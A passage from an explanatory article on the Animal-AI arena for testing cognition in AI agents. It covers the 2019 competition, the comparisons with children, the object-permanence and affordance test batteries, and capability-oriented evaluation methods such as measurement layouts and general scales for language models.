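# The Legacy of Benjamin Beyret's Animal-AI Project for Measuring AI Cognition

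## The arena and the 2019 competition

Animal-AI is a simulated three-dimensional arena in which researchers give artificial agents the kind of problem that psychologists give animals, where the agent has to get to food somewhere among walls, ramps and boxes. Six researchers released it in 2019. Benjamin Beyret, Matthew Crosby and Murray Shanahan worked at Imperial College London, Lucy Cheke and Marta Halina at the University of Cambridge, and José Hernández-Orallo at the Universitat Politècnica de València. All six also belonged to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which is based in Cambridge. Beyret was lead author of the paper describing the arena. Crosby was lead author of the papers on that year's competition, the Animal-AI Olympics, for which teams trained agents to take tests that the organisers kept secret.

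The tests come from comparative cognition, which compares the mental abilities of animals through controlled experiments. Crosby, Beyret and Halina gave a long-term reason for borrowing from this field in *The Animal AI Olympics*, their 2019 announcement in the journal Nature Machine Intelligence, where they called animal-level intelligence "a natural stepping stone" to human-level AI. Crosby, Beyret and colleagues (2020) explained the reasoning in *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition*. Tests for animals are simplified versions of problems that living things evolved to solve, and passing them often requires understanding how objects behave and what one's own actions will cause. The founders regarded these abilities as the basis of common sense and thought AI research had skipped them.

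### The complaint about games

By 2019, AI systems outperformed people at chess, Go, StarCraft II and many old Atari games. Much of this success came from reinforcement learning, training an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In *The Animal-AI Environment*, Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019) objected that most tests of such agents reused the training tasks or varied them only slightly. A high score could then mean that the agent had learned something about how its world works, or merely a routine that fits one game. Crosby, Beyret and Halina pointed to AlphaZero, a program that can learn to play several board games better than humans but needs extensive retraining for each new one.

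Animal researchers have been working on the same ambiguity for a century. In an interview with IEEE Spectrum before the competition, Crosby described one of their classic experiments. An experimenter repeatedly hides food under cup A, then takes it out in full view and puts it under cup B. Chimpanzees go straight to B, but many other animals go back to A. Both kinds of animal would look equally competent until that last trial, so a test that repeated the training would not have revealed the difference.

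In a good experiment of this sort, researchers assume some basics (the animal can move, can tell shapes apart and wants food) and make success depend on the one ability under study. They then have to rule out every other way of finding the food, such as following a scent trail in a maze. They often record only an animal's first attempt at a new apparatus, because by the tenth it may have learned a sequence of moves that happens to work.

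### Inside the arena

The arena is a fenced square of 40×40 units with a tiled floor. The agent is a sphere one unit across. At each time step it can push itself forward, backward or neither, and turn a few degrees left, right or not at all, which gives nine possible actions. It cannot jump or grasp objects, but it can climb ramps and push boxes by driving into them. Its only inputs are a colour image from a single camera and a reading of its own speed. Beyret and colleagues deliberately kept the body simple so that a failed test would be less likely to result from poor motor control.

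The arena can contain seven classes of object. Food spheres are green or gold, and each is worth points equal to its diameter. Red spheres subtract points. Coloured zones on the floor carry penalties, and the most severe end the episode. The remaining objects are walls and tunnels, some of them transparent, ramps, cardboard boxes, and L- or U-shaped blocks that can serve as tools. An experimenter can switch the lights off, which replaces the camera image with black.

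The agent also loses 1/*T* of a point at every step, where *T* is the episode's step limit, so it loses one point in total if it reaches the limit. If the food is worth 2 and the limit is 250 steps, an agent that reaches the food at step 125 ends with 1.5, and one that never finds it ends with −1.

One task places food inside a transparent cylinder, a setup psychologists have used to study self-control in animals. The cylinder lies on its side with both ends open, and the food is a green sphere that the agent's camera can see from the start. If the agent drives straight at the sphere, it hits the cylinder wall and can keep pushing until time runs out. To pass, it has to turn away from the food, go round to an open end, turn back and drive in. The food may be out of the camera's view for part of the route. The agent passes if its total reward clears a threshold, which the organisers generally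 set so that collecting all the available food in time was enough.

An agent may fail this task because it cannot override a learned habit of driving at anything green, because it has never met a transparent wall, or because it steers badly. Experimenters can assume that a rat or a crow has much of the background competence the task requires, but they cannot assume this of an artificial agent. The founders therefore supplied a "playground" for training and filled a good part of the test set with introductory tasks that isolate one element of the arena at a time.

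### Secret tests, open training

A developer who knew about the cylinder task could train an agent on a thousand cylinders, and the agent could then pass without demonstrating self-control. So the organisers held out every test, keeping it hidden from both the agents and their developers during training. This put the agents roughly in the position of an animal meeting an apparatus for the first time.

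Training, by contrast, had no restrictions. Beyret and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew which environments help an agent learn transferable skills, and they wanted entrants to help find out. Teams could arrange the seven classes of object however they liked, and the tests contained nothing from outside those classes. They acknowledged that this freedom makes the results harder to interpret. If an agent trained with one algorithm beats an agent trained with another, the reason may be the algorithm, the arenas its developers built for training, or both.

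The secrecy was also incomplete. According to the competition's code repository, Animal-AI Olympics, teams could submit an agent to a server that ran it on all 300 tests and returned the number passed, in total and by category. Teams could not watch the agent take the tests, but over four months they could learn which changes raised which scores.

Beyret and colleagues tried out the separation of training from testing on a small scale, using mazes. They trained two kinds of agent with identical settings using PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The maze-trained agent practised only on randomised 2×2 mazes. The wall-trained agent practised without mazes, in arenas with randomly scattered walls, and moved on to a more crowded arena whenever it had succeeded in 85% of 600 episodes. Once both had stopped improving, the researchers picked the best agent of each kind and ran it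 on four types of maze, each less like the 2×2 pattern than the one before. The table gives the success rates, with the average reward (out of 2) in brackets.

| Training | 2×2 maze | 3×3 maze | Scrambled maze | Circular maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 mazes | 99% (1.82) | 78% (1.18) | 55% (0.51) | 41% (0.12) |
| Scattered walls | 64% (0.70) | 70% (0.92) | 53% (0.40) | 39% (0.03) |

The maze-trained agent's score fell 58 percentage points between the first maze and the last, and the wall-trained agent's fell 25. This is decent support for the complaint about games, since a score of 99% on familiar mazes was a very poor guide to how the agent would do in a circular one. It is much weaker support for the idea that varied training produces better navigators. The wall-trained agent did not score higher on any maze, and its score fell less partly because it started lower. With only one hand-picked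 agent for each kind of training, the two-point gaps in the last two columns could easily be noise. Beyret and colleagues called the experiment a toy example.

### The competition

The competition ran from 1 July to 1 November 2019. Crosby, Beyret and Halina had announced 100 tasks, but the final set, now known as the Animal-AI Testbed, had 300, each in three slightly different variants, for 900 in all. About 60 teams took part, and most of them used some form of deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network chooses the actions. At the half-way point, the leading agents passed around 40% of the tests. Beyret and colleagues assumed that human performance would be close to 100%, and a later study with children tested this assumption.

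Denys Makoviichuk won with an agent entered as "Trrrrr". It used PPO and a network with two parts, one that processes the camera image and one that carries information forward from earlier time steps. Makoviichuk built training arenas by hand, trained the agent, watched how it behaved on his own private test set, adjusted the arenas, the algorithm or the rewards, and then repeated the process. At one stage he added a small bonus for upward movement, which made the agent seek out ramps. A 2025 paper led by Konstantinos Voudouris, also titled *The Animal-AI Environment*, describes a later version of the arena and reports that Makoviichuk's agent trained for 70 million steps. The runner-up, "ironbar", was another customised PPO agent and trained for 20 million steps.

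The ramp bonus is an example of what open training allowed. The agent's habit of looking for ramps came from a person's guess about the tests, so it is little evidence that the agent had worked out what ramps are for. The agent also did not win the ramp tasks. According to the organisers' task-by-task results on the Animal-AI Olympics website, ironbar had the best score on them, with 10 of 27.

For comparison, Crosby and colleagues ran a simple hand-coded agent through the same tests. It adds up the colours of the pixels in the left and right halves of its camera image, then steers towards food and away from penalties. It has no learning or memory. The next table compares its scores with those of the competitors, as the share of test variants passed. The mean covers only the entrants that beat the hand-coded agent overall, so it is higher than the mean for all entrants would be.

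| Type of task | Hand-coded agent | Best entrant | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y-mazes | 72.5% | 88.4% | 76.3% |
| Detours, including cylinders | 0.0% | 31.1% | 17.5% |
| Object permanence | 0.0% | 25.6% | 8.0% |
| Tool use | 0.8% | 9.5% | 3.4% |
| Support and gravity | 40.7% | 44.4% | 30.6% |

A Y-maze offers a choice between two arms, usually with the contents of both visible. The entrants did well at this, but so did a rule about counting coloured pixels, so a score in the seventies is almost no evidence of cognition. Detour tests are more informative because the pixel rule fails all of them, but the entrants' results varied widely within the category. On the nine cylinder tests, the best agent passed seven and the top ten teams averaged 48%. On the other 36 detour tests, where the agent has to get around an obstacle, the best agent passed twelve and the top ten averaged 12%. If both sets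 of tests measured the same ability to turn away from a reward in order to reach it, one would expect the scores to be closer.

Object permanence means behaving as though an object still exists when it is out of sight. In these tasks the food moves behind something, and the agent has to go and get it. Chicks a few days old succeed at versions of this. The best entrant passed about a quarter of the tests, and the average was 8%. Entrants did even worse on tool use, where none reached 10%. In those tasks the food is out of reach until the agent moves another object, for instance by pushing a box or using a block to drag the food clear of a penalty zone.

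Support and gravity tasks involve food that falls or rests on top of other objects. The average entrant did worse on these tasks than the hand-coded agent, and also did worse, by smaller margins, on delayed gratification and counting tasks. Crosby and colleagues watched the agents and found that many failed to recognise food in the top half of the camera image. Presumably they had trained mostly with food on the floor and had never learned to connect a green sphere higher up with reward. The hand-coded agent avoids this problem because it counts green pixels anywhere in the image. So for many entrants, a category meant to test reasoning about falling objects had tested whether they could spot food above the horizon. The scores alone could not distinguish this failure from a poor grasp of gravity.

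### General agents and specialised ones

Crosby and colleagues also asked whether the better entrants did well in all categories or owed their totals to a few strong ones. For each agent, they calculated the mean of its category scores and the standard deviation, which measures how far the scores spread around the mean. For example, on a test with five categories, an agent that scores 0.4 in every category and one that scores 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0 both have a mean of 0.4, so they would tie in a league table. But the first agent's standard deviation is 0, while the second's is 0.49, the largest possible for that mean.

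Each entrant's spread can be plotted against its mean. A curve across the top marks the most specialised agent possible at each mean, one that is perfect in some categories and fails completely in the rest. Below the curve, Crosby and colleagues drew a diagonal, based on the spread of a uniform distribution, to separate relatively general agents from relatively specialised ones. Only Trrrrr and ironbar, the two entrants with the best overall results, fell on the general side.

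That pattern is suggestive, but there are reasons to be cautious about it. The hand-coded agent sits very close to the diagonal, so an agent can land near the line without learning anything. The spread also depends on how hard the organisers made each category. They put Y-mazes and tool use in the same test set, and an agent with perfectly balanced abilities would still score unevenly on those two. The two "general" agents were also only relatively general, since each passed fewer than a tenth of the tool-use tests.

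Anyone comparing the papers on the competition will run into different totals. Crosby and colleagues count 60 teams, Voudouris's 2025 paper gives placings out of 64, and Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, a statistical re-analysis of the entrants, had data on 68 agents. The tasks come sorted in two ways as well. The 2020 paper uses 12 types, but the competition itself used ten levels of 30 tasks each, and so did most later work. Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, list the levels in order of increasing difficulty:

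1. Food retrieval
2. Preferences, including most of the Y-mazes
3. Static obstacles, including most detours and all the cylinders
4. Avoidance of penalties
5. Spatial reasoning and support
6. Generalisation, with the colours of the surroundings changed
7. Internal modelling, with the lights going out
8. Object permanence and working memory
9. Numerosity and advanced preferences
10. Causal reasoning, including most of the tool use

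## Later versions and the comparison with children, 2020 to 2025

The organisers of the competition had assumed that people would pass nearly all of the tests, but nobody had checked. Awkward controls or a poor view can make a virtual task harder than the physical one it copies, and it would be unfair to hold a low score on such a task against an AI agent. Voudouris and colleagues turned part of the testbed into an online game and gave it to children aged 6 to 10. In the years that followed, the group used the arena less for contests and more for experiments, which researchers could design to test one ability at a time and run on both people and AI agents.

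### Children in the arena

Voudouris and colleagues drew four tasks at random from each of the ten levels, 40 in all. The children played at home, after watching a two-minute video and playing as many tutorial rounds as they wanted. They took the levels in order and had twice as long for each task as the AI agents, to allow for slower reactions. The analysis covers 52 of the 59 children who finished. The other seven had failed too many of the four easiest tasks, and some children had reported browser crashes. The same cut-off left 30 of the competition's agents.

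The children collected 61% of the available points on average and the agents 34%. The two groups did not differ significantly on levels 1 and 2 (food retrieval and simple preferences), but the children scored higher on all the others. The gap was widest on level 3, which requires getting around static obstacles. A randomly chosen agent would outscore a randomly chosen child only about 3% of the time on that level, and about 5% of the time on level 8, which tests object permanence and working memory.

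Trrrrr and ironbar, the two best agents in the competition, did better than the average child on three of the four food-retrieval tasks. On the fourth, which required collecting ten pieces of food scattered among ten harmful red spheres, ironbar beat the average child but Trrrrr fell well behind. Quick reactions may account for much of the agents' success. Both agents also did well on some tasks in which the lights go out, but they received their speed as a number, whereas the children had to read it off the screen.

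Ironbar and Trrrrr, the two entrants that had looked relatively general in 2019, each scored higher overall than about 22% of the children, but their results on individual levels differed. Ironbar was at the 97th percentile of the children on level 1 and at the 1st on level 6, which changes the colours and shapes of the surroundings. Trrrrr was at the 46th and 18th percentiles on those levels, and at the very bottom on object permanence. The agents also differed on two tasks testing delayed gratification, where the best result comes from waiting. Ironbar passed the first and did badly on the second, which has periods of darkness, while Trrrrr did the reverse. Voudouris and colleagues suspected that neither agent had a general ability to wait, and that something about each layout happened to suit one of them.

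The assumption about people was half right. At least six children solved each of the 40 tasks, so none was impossible. But the children's average score was below the average pass mark, and they did poorly on tool use. In two of the tool-use tasks, the player must drag food out of a penalty zone with a hook-shaped block. Infants manage a comparable string-pulling task in the laboratory at about 42 weeks. But the arena has no "pull" action, so the player must either turn away from the food and push the hook's handle or reverse into the handle, and the hook is too big to see all at once. A six-year-old who fails these tasks probably still has the understanding that infants show in the laboratory.

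The children's results fell into two loose clusters, which were associated with how often they played joystick-controlled games but not with age. Since no researcher was present, some children may have had help from a parent or an older sibling. The study is good evidence that the 2019 agents were far behind children on most of these tasks, but weaker evidence about which abilities the agents lacked.

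### Separating memory from navigation

Four tasks per level are too few to establish that an agent lacks object permanence. Researchers in Cambridge and Valencia therefore built much larger test batteries for RECOG-AI, a project funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Alva Markelius, who helped design one of the batteries, describes the method on a project page, *AI affordance understanding*. The designers start with a capability, such as object permanence, and translate it into a skill, such as finding a reward that has gone out of view. They then build tests of that skill and generate many instances of each test with different surface features. They base any conclusion about the capability on the whole pattern of passes and failures.

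Voudouris, Donnelly, Rutar and colleagues presented the object-permanence battery, O-PIAAGETS, in *Evaluating object permanence in embodied agents using the animal-AI environment* (2022). It has more than 12,000 tasks, and its name is a play on that of the developmental psychologist Jean Piaget. Rutar, Markelius and colleagues designed a second battery, GIBSONA, with more than 5,000 tasks, to study affordances (*General interaction battery*, 2025). Affordances are the actions that an object makes possible for a particular agent. In the arena, for example, a ramp affords climbing only if it is not too steep. A program that labels photographs could recognise the ramp without being able to tell whether an agent could climb it. Rutar (2025), reviewing ways of testing how AI systems understand objects, favoured interactive tests because an affordance depends on the agent's own properties as well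 as on the object and its surroundings.

The Grid Task in O-PIAAGETS, adapted from a test for primates, shows how the batteries work. The agent stands at the top of a large ramp and watches a piece of food fall into one of 4, 8 or 12 holes in the floor, which are deep enough to hide it. To pass, the agent has to go down to the right hole and drop into it. The control version has much the same layout, but its holes are shallow, so the food stays in view. An agent that fails both versions may simply be bad at getting around. An agent that passes only the control is more likely to have trouble keeping track of food it cannot see than trouble getting around.

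Passing the hidden version does not prove object permanence. An agent could follow the rule "go to where the food was last visible and search from there" without treating the food as something that still exists. The battery therefore also includes tasks, based on experiments with chicks, in which food rolls from the middle of the arena towards one side. In some of them, the lights go out while the food is midway between the two sides, so the last-seen rule does not help. When the lights come back on, the food is behind a wall, and the agent has to infer the correct side from the food's earlier movement or from the fact that only one wall could hide it. The rule "look behind the biggest wall" would solve many of the chick tasks, but it fails on the Grid Task, which has no walls to choose between.

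### Trained agents and hidden food

In *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Voudouris, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave these tasks to 30 children aged 4 to 7, this time in person, and to ten trained agents. Five of the agents used PPO and five used Dreamer-v3, a newer reinforcement learning algorithm that also learns to predict the results of its actions. For comparison, the researchers also tested agents that moved at random and a hand-coded agent that approached food and steered round obstacles but had no memory. They would count a trained agent's results as robust evidence of object permanence only if it beat the hand-coded agent.

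The table shows the percentage of tasks that the children and selected agents passed. "Visible" refers to the control versions. The basic tasks test simple skills such as approaching food and avoiding penalty zones.

| Player | Basic | Grid, visible | Grid, hidden | Chick, visible | Chick, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 99 | 71 | 69 | 71 | 68 |
| Hand-coded, no memory | 99 | 58 | 4 | 68 | 49 |
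| Dreamer-v3, trained on basic tasks | 80 | 44 | 4 | 13 | 7 |
| Dreamer-v3, trained on basic and visible tasks | 18 | 70 | 6 | 41 | 21 |
| Dreamer-v3, trained on basic tasks and samples of both kinds | 11 | 21 | 6 | 27 | 25 |
| PPO, trained on basic tasks | 75 | 28 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Random | 34 | 9 | 3 | 7 | 3 |

On the Grid Task, hiding the food made almost no difference to the children but sharply lowered the score of every agent that could do the visible version. The most striking drop, from 70% to 6%, came from a Dreamer-v3 agent that had trained on the visible tasks but never on the hidden ones, so the comparison is not quite fair. The Dreamer-v3 agent that trained only on basic tasks had seen neither version, and it still fell from 44% to 4%. These agents did worse on the hidden version than an agent that always dropped into a random hole, which would pass 8% to 25% of the time, depending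 on the number of holes. Presumably, they had no reason to go to any hole once they could see nothing green.

The chick tasks are less decisive, since an agent with no memory passed 49% of the hidden versions by approaching food whenever it came into view. No trained agent came close to that rate, so none met the researchers' standard. In a third kind of task, food fell into one of three cups, and even the control was hard. The children passed 61% of the hidden versions and 47% of the visible ones, though each child played only one visible version.

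Training also went wrong for some of the agents. The two Dreamer-v3 agents with broader training passed fewer basic tasks than agents moving at random, even though they had trained on those tasks. The Dreamer-v3 agent with the longest training passed less than 2% of all tasks. It is hard to tell whether agents like these lack object permanence in particular or have failed to learn much at all. Voudouris, Liu and colleagues rightly limited their negative conclusion to the settings and training programmes they had used.

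### Animal-AI 3

The team announced a major new version of the arena, Animal-AI 3, in December 2023. Voudouris's 2025 paper in Behavior Research Methods gives the full account but omits the number from its title. The basic arena is the same, but it runs faster and is more fun to play, and children can now steer a hedgehog, a panda or a pig. More importantly, new objects and settings let researchers reproduce experiments that were awkward or impossible in the 2019 version.

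A button makes food appear when the agent drives into it. Researchers can use it to build an operant chamber, the box in which a rat learns to press a lever for food. Dispensers release food through a hatch, like the feeding machines in animal laboratories, and a tree-shaped one drops fruit on the ground for foraging experiments. Sign boards display symbols or patterns that have no value in themselves. An experimenter can pair a symbol with food and see whether the agent learns to treat it as a signal, as in classic conditioning experiments.

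Experimenters can also freeze the agent for the first part of a task while everything else keeps moving. This is useful for object-permanence experiments, where the subject has to watch the food disappear before it starts to search. Ripening food gains value over time and decaying food loses it, so both are useful for testing whether an animal will wait for a better meal or hurry to one that is about to spoil.

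Voudouris and his co-authors tried out the new version with three experiments. The first was a foraging task with ten pieces of fruit under a tree. After a million training steps, PPO and Dreamer-v3 did far better than chance, and Dreamer-v3 did about as well as a hand-coded agent.

The second was an operant chamber. The button stood against one side of the arena with walls around three of its faces, and the agent started from a random position. After two million training steps, PPO had not learned to press the button. The researchers then tried what animal trainers call shaping, first placing the agent right in front of the button, where it would probably hit the button by accident, and then moving the starting point further away in stages. With shaping, PPO solved some layouts, but its results were still not significantly better than chance. Dreamer-v3 learned to press the button without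 shaping and did better with it. But the researchers trained only one agent under each condition, so the statistical test compares two particular agents and is weak evidence of how reliably shaping would help in repeated training runs.

For the third experiment they went back to the 900 tests of 2019. By then the tests were public, and the researchers put one of the three variants of every task into the training set. PPO and Dreamer-v3 began with level 1 and added a level every two million steps, then spent a final five million on all ten levels, 25 million steps altogether. The paper gives the places the new agents would have taken among 64 in the competition:

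| Agent | Place out of 64 |
|---|---|
| Trrrrr | 1 |
| ironbar | 2 |
| Dreamer-v3 | 25 |
| Hand-coded agent | 27 |
| Random agent | 60 |
| PPO | 61 |

This is a poor result for two well-regarded algorithms that had practised on a version of every task. The 2019 entrants had seen none of the tasks. Dreamer-v3 beat chance on only four levels: food retrieval, preferences, generalisation and internal modelling. Compared with the random agent, the odds of passing a test (the ratio of passes to failures) were about 6.5 times as high for Dreamer-v3, 22 times as high for Trrrrr and ironbar, and 47 times as high for the children, who had played only the 40-task subset.

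Voudouris and his co-authors wrote that longer training and a better curriculum (the choice and order of training tasks) could improve the scores, and suggested trying a curriculum that adapts to the agent's progress. The curriculum looks like the bigger problem. Ironbar did far better after only 20 million steps of training on arenas its developer had designed for the purpose. The staged schedule also gave hard tasks very little practice. If each stage divided its steps evenly, a level 1 task got about 210,000 steps and a level 10 task about 23,000. Dreamer-v3's 25th place therefore reflects one way of training it, not necessarily the limit of what the algorithm can learn.

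### A laboratory for animal researchers

The software now comes with a library of animal experiments for the arena, including both batteries and over 260,000 basic tasks. In January 2025 the team described it as under constant development and planned to add arenas of different sizes. Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues also used it to test language models in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024). *Articulated Animal AI* (2024) describes a related environment whose agent has limbs.

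Animal-AI appeals to people who study animals because it supports what could be called computational comparative cognition: writing a theory of how an animal learns as a working program, then putting the program through the animal's experiment. Psychologists still disagree, for instance, about how infants and animals keep track of hidden objects. To write a program, researchers have to specify what the animal remembers and when it forgets, which a verbal theory can leave vague. They can then compare the program's successes and mistakes with the animal's, change one part of the program and run it again. If the program does something unexpected, they can design a new experiment to see whether real animals do the same. In 2021, Lind and Vinken used a variation on the testbed to ask whether associative learning, the linking of cues and actions with rewards, could be the general process behind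 intelligent behaviour in animals.

A matching pass rate would be weak support for such a theory, because two very different mechanisms can solve the same maze. The arena records the player's position at every step, so researchers can compare routes, hesitations and errors more closely. Ideally, animals would play the same tasks, and Voudouris and colleagues suggested in 2022 that they might use joysticks, touchscreens or a physical copy of the arena. This is plausible, since chimpanzees have already learned to find hidden fruit in a different virtual world. The only living players in the 2022 and 2024 studies were children.

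## From test scores to estimated abilities, 2021 to 2026

An agent that fails to fetch hidden food may lack object permanence, but it may also have forgotten where the food went or fallen off a ramp on the way. Its average score doesn't distinguish between these causes. Control tasks like those in O-PIAAGETS help, but many tasks make several demands at once, and comparing pass rates by eye soon becomes hard.

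Results from other tasks can narrow down why an agent failed. If the agent handles ramps well when the food is in view, and does well on other tests of memory, the most likely cause is difficulty with object permanence. From 2021 on, researchers in Cambridge and Valencia tried to turn this kind of reasoning into a statistical method.

### Performance and ability

In a 2017 review article, José Hernández-Orallo, one of Animal-AI's founders, had distinguished task-oriented measurement, which reports how well a system does on a particular set of tasks, from ability-oriented measurement, which estimates a property of the system that should stay the same when the tasks change. A pass rate doesn't measure such a property, because it falls when someone adds harder tasks.

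Hernández-Orallo applies the distinction to his own work too. With many others, he co-authored BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests whose title refers to quantifying the capabilities of language models. On his website he comments, "But we do not measure capabilities (only performance) there despite the title!"

RECOG-AI (Robust Evaluation of Cognitive Capabilities and Generality in Artificial Intelligence), the DARPA-funded project behind O-PIAAGETS, was an attempt to measure capabilities. It ran from 2021 to 2023, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence divided it into three parts: a framework for mapping a capability to a set of tests and back, a way of reinterpreting existing AI benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) in terms of the capabilities they require, and a new benchmark built on Animal-AI.

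The project belonged to a wider programme at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. According to the centre's *Kinds of intelligence* page, the programme aims to map the possible forms of intelligence, whether biological, artificial or hybrid. Another of its projects, the "Atlas of Intelligences", collects research on subjects ranging from hagfish to bee colonies.

### How a measurement layout works

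The group calls its approach capability-oriented evaluation. It estimates a system's abilities from the demands of the tasks the system passes and fails. The main tool is the measurement layout, which Burden and colleagues introduced in 2023. A layout is a probabilistic model that links the demands of each task to the system's abilities and predicts the chance of success. Someone who knows the tasks well has to design the layout.

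Their simplest layout covers tasks in which an agent has to spot food and go to it. It includes two abilities, navigation and vision, each measured in the same units as the matching demand. For example, navigation ability is measured as a distance, because food that is further away demands more navigation. The calculation has four steps.

1. Subtract each demand from the matching ability to get a margin. For navigation, the demand is the distance to the food, increased by half if the food starts behind the agent. The layout also adjusts this margin for any habit of veering left or right. For vision, the demand rises as the food gets smaller.
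2. Turn each margin *m* into a probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−*m*)). A margin of 0 gives 50%, a margin of 2 gives 88% and a margin of −2 gives 12%.
3. Multiply the probabilities. Good steering is no use to an agent that cannot see the food, so neither ability can make up for the other. If one could, the designer would add them instead.
4. Blend the result with a constant, giving the constant more weight the noisier the agent is. This allows for successes and failures that the demands do not explain.

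The abilities, the left-right bias and the noise level make up the agent's cognitive profile. If the profile is known, the four steps predict results on new tasks. In practice it is unknown, so the researchers use the same model to estimate it from the agent's results by Bayesian inference. They begin with a wide range of possible profiles and shift probability towards those that would have made the observed results likely.

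In a small example with invented numbers and no bias or noise, agent A has a navigation ability of 4 and a memory ability of 1, and agent B has the reverse. The agents face two tasks, each with food 3 units away. The food stays hidden for 3 seconds in the first task and is never hidden in the second.

| Task | Agent A: chance of passing | Agent B: chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Distance 3, hidden for 3 seconds | 0.73 × 0.12 = 9% | 0.12 × 0.73 = 9% |
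| Distance 3, never hidden | 0.73 × 0.73 = 53% | 0.12 × 0.98 = 12% |

If an unknown agent is equally likely to be A or B, failing the first task doesn't change the odds, since both would probably fail. If it then passes the second, the odds become 53 to 12 in favor of A, a probability of 82%. Passing another task like the second raises the probability to 95%. These passes, on tasks that require no memory, begin to suggest that the agent failed the hidden-food task because of a memory problem.

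The real calculation considers a continuous range of values for each ability and produces an average and a margin of error. It uses only the results of the agent under study. Item response theory, the statistical method behind many standardised exams, instead usually estimates people's abilities and the difficulty of questions together from the results of a whole group. With AI, the group changes every few months, so under that method an old system's estimated ability could change because somebody released a new one.

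### Testing the method on the Olympics entrants

Burden and colleagues first applied the method to 68 entrants in the 2019 competition, using 69 task variants that required only simple food-seeking. The furthest food was at 5.3 on their distance scale, so navigation ability runs from 0 to 5.3. Visual ability runs from 0 to 1.9.

An agent called Juohmaru passed 54% of these tasks. Its estimated navigation ability was 2.50, give or take 1.08, and its visual ability was 0.92, give or take 0.44. It failed more often when the food was small, distant or behind it, which largely fits the layout's assumptions. Another agent, AirbrainNM, also passed 54%, but its estimates were 1.50 for navigation and 1.32 for vision. An average score hides this kind of difference, but the margins of error here are so wide that the two agents may not differ at all. The 69 tasks are probably too few to tell them apart.

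To test the predictions, the researchers set aside a random fifth of the tasks, estimated each profile from the rest and forecast the missing results. They repeated this 15 times and scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the actual result, where lower is better. For agents that passed between 20% and 70% of the tasks, the layout's forecasts scored better than forecasts based on the agent's average pass rate.

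Agents outside that range leave less to explain, because an agent that passes nearly everything is easy to predict from its average. The published formula also caps visual ability at 1.9, so the visual probability cannot exceed 87% even for the largest food. The formula must therefore underestimate the competition's winner, Trrrrr, which passed 99% of these tasks.

### Testing it on agents with known abilities

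Nobody knew the true abilities of the Olympics entrants, so good forecasts could not show that the profiles were right. For a second test, the researchers split into two teams. Team A invented 30 agents and generated their results on 2,188 tasks from O-PIAAGETS. Each agent was a set of rules, such as "passes 95% of tasks, but only 10% of those with a ramp", and never moved around the arena. Team B saw only the results and had to work out what each agent could do, using a layout with seven abilities, including object permanence.

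Team B described about 75% of the agents correctly. It did particularly well with agents that had object permanence and one specific weakness, such as ramps or poor eyesight. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error (root mean square) in the object-permanence estimate was 0.28 across all 30 agents, but 0.13 for the 13 agents that Team A had built only from features in Team B's layout. So the method works much better when the designer has thought of the right features, which is hard to guarantee with a real agent.

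The layout's forecasts beat the average pass rate for 21 of the 30 agents, tied for four and did worse for five. Yet some of its best forecasts, those for Agent 23, came with a wrong diagnosis. The agent could find hidden food under cups but not in the other kinds of test. The layout had no feature for the kind of test, and among the tests of object permanence only the cup tasks lacked platforms. Team B therefore concluded that the agent had poor object permanence and trouble with platforms. The forecasts were still almost perfect, with a Brier score of 0.012 against 0.250 for the average pass rate. The two explanations fit these tasks equally well but would predict different results on a cup task with a platform. Accurate forecasts are therefore weak evidence that a profile describes an agent's real abilities.

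The most serious failures involved two agents that Team A called "fraudsters". They had no object permanence and went to the place where they had last seen the food. One passed 99% of the tasks and the other 94%, and Team B credited both with object permanence. This strategy fails only on some of the chick tasks. Just 36 of the 2,188 tasks were chick tasks that required object permanence, so failing them had little weight against about two thousand successes.

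The battery was built to distinguish object permanence from a simple rule that imitates it. Animal researchers would give most weight to the few tasks on which the two explanations predict different results, but the layout gave those tasks no special weight. Burden and colleagues recognised the problem and suggested giving such tasks more influence when an agent does well on everything else, though someone would still have to think of the rule first.

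### General scales for language models

Layouts also take a lot of work, since experts have to design one for each kind of task and label every task with its demands. The researchers next replaced the separate layouts with one set of scales for any question put to a language model, and had another language model do the labelling. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), including Burden, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo, set out this method, often called ADeLe, in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. Nature published the paper in April 2026.

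Of the 18 scales, eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, five cover fields of knowledge, and two measure how unusual a question is and how long it takes to answer. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or more", with a written description and three examples for every level. For instance, a puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

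GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings correlated well with those that five people had agreed on (0.86 on average, where 1 is perfect). This did for language benchmarks roughly what the second part of RECOG-AI had proposed. The ratings are also relevant to construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to. For example, a set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also made considerable demands on most of the other scales.

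To estimate a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues use only the questions that demand at least as much on that scale as on any other. They fit a logistic curve to the model's success rate at each level of demand. The ability is the level at which the model has a 50% chance of success. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science and correctly answered 62% of the questions used for that estimate. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower the model's accuracy to below 40%, but its estimated ability would stay at 4.3.

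The general scales are simpler than a measurement layout, but they treat one ability at a time. A layout estimates all the abilities together, so success on one task can change the explanation for failure on another. The scales also overlap. Questions that demand a lot of abstraction tend to demand a lot of logic and critical thinking too, which makes it harder to tell which weak ability caused a model to fail.

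To forecast whether a language model would answer a question correctly, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of 15 models. Each predictor used the question's 18 demand levels and a measure of how easy the answer is to guess. They compared this approach with one predictor that used a numerical summary of the question's words and another that was a fine-tuned language model. The table shows how often each predictor gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.50.

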